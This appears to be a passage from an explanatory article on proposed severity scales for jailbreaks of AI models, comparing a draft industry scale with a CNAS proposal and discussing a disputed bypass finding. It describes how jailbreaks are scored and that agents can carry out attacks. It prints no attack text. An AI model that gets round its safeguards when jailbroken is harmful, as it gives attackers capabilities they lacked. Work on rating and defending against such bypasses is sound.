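After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things: how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. They may raise the resulting level if it seems too low, but may not lower it.

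A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, but one that did so today would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but the baseline rises as models improve. If five companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak filters, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero, even though attackers would be much better off than before. Regulators would need to track the baseline as well as the score.

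CNAS proposed a different scale in June. It also considers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it. It adds whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks. This matters because an agent can carry out an attack as well as describe one. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then rate it, so that companies would not rate jailbreaks of their own products.

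Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, in which weaker models could do the same, but would rank near the top on the account in Fox Business. With a shared scale, officials would have known to test how much the bypass added to what other models could already do, though the scale itself could not have shown which account was true. Neither proposal specifies the score at which a developer should withdraw a model.
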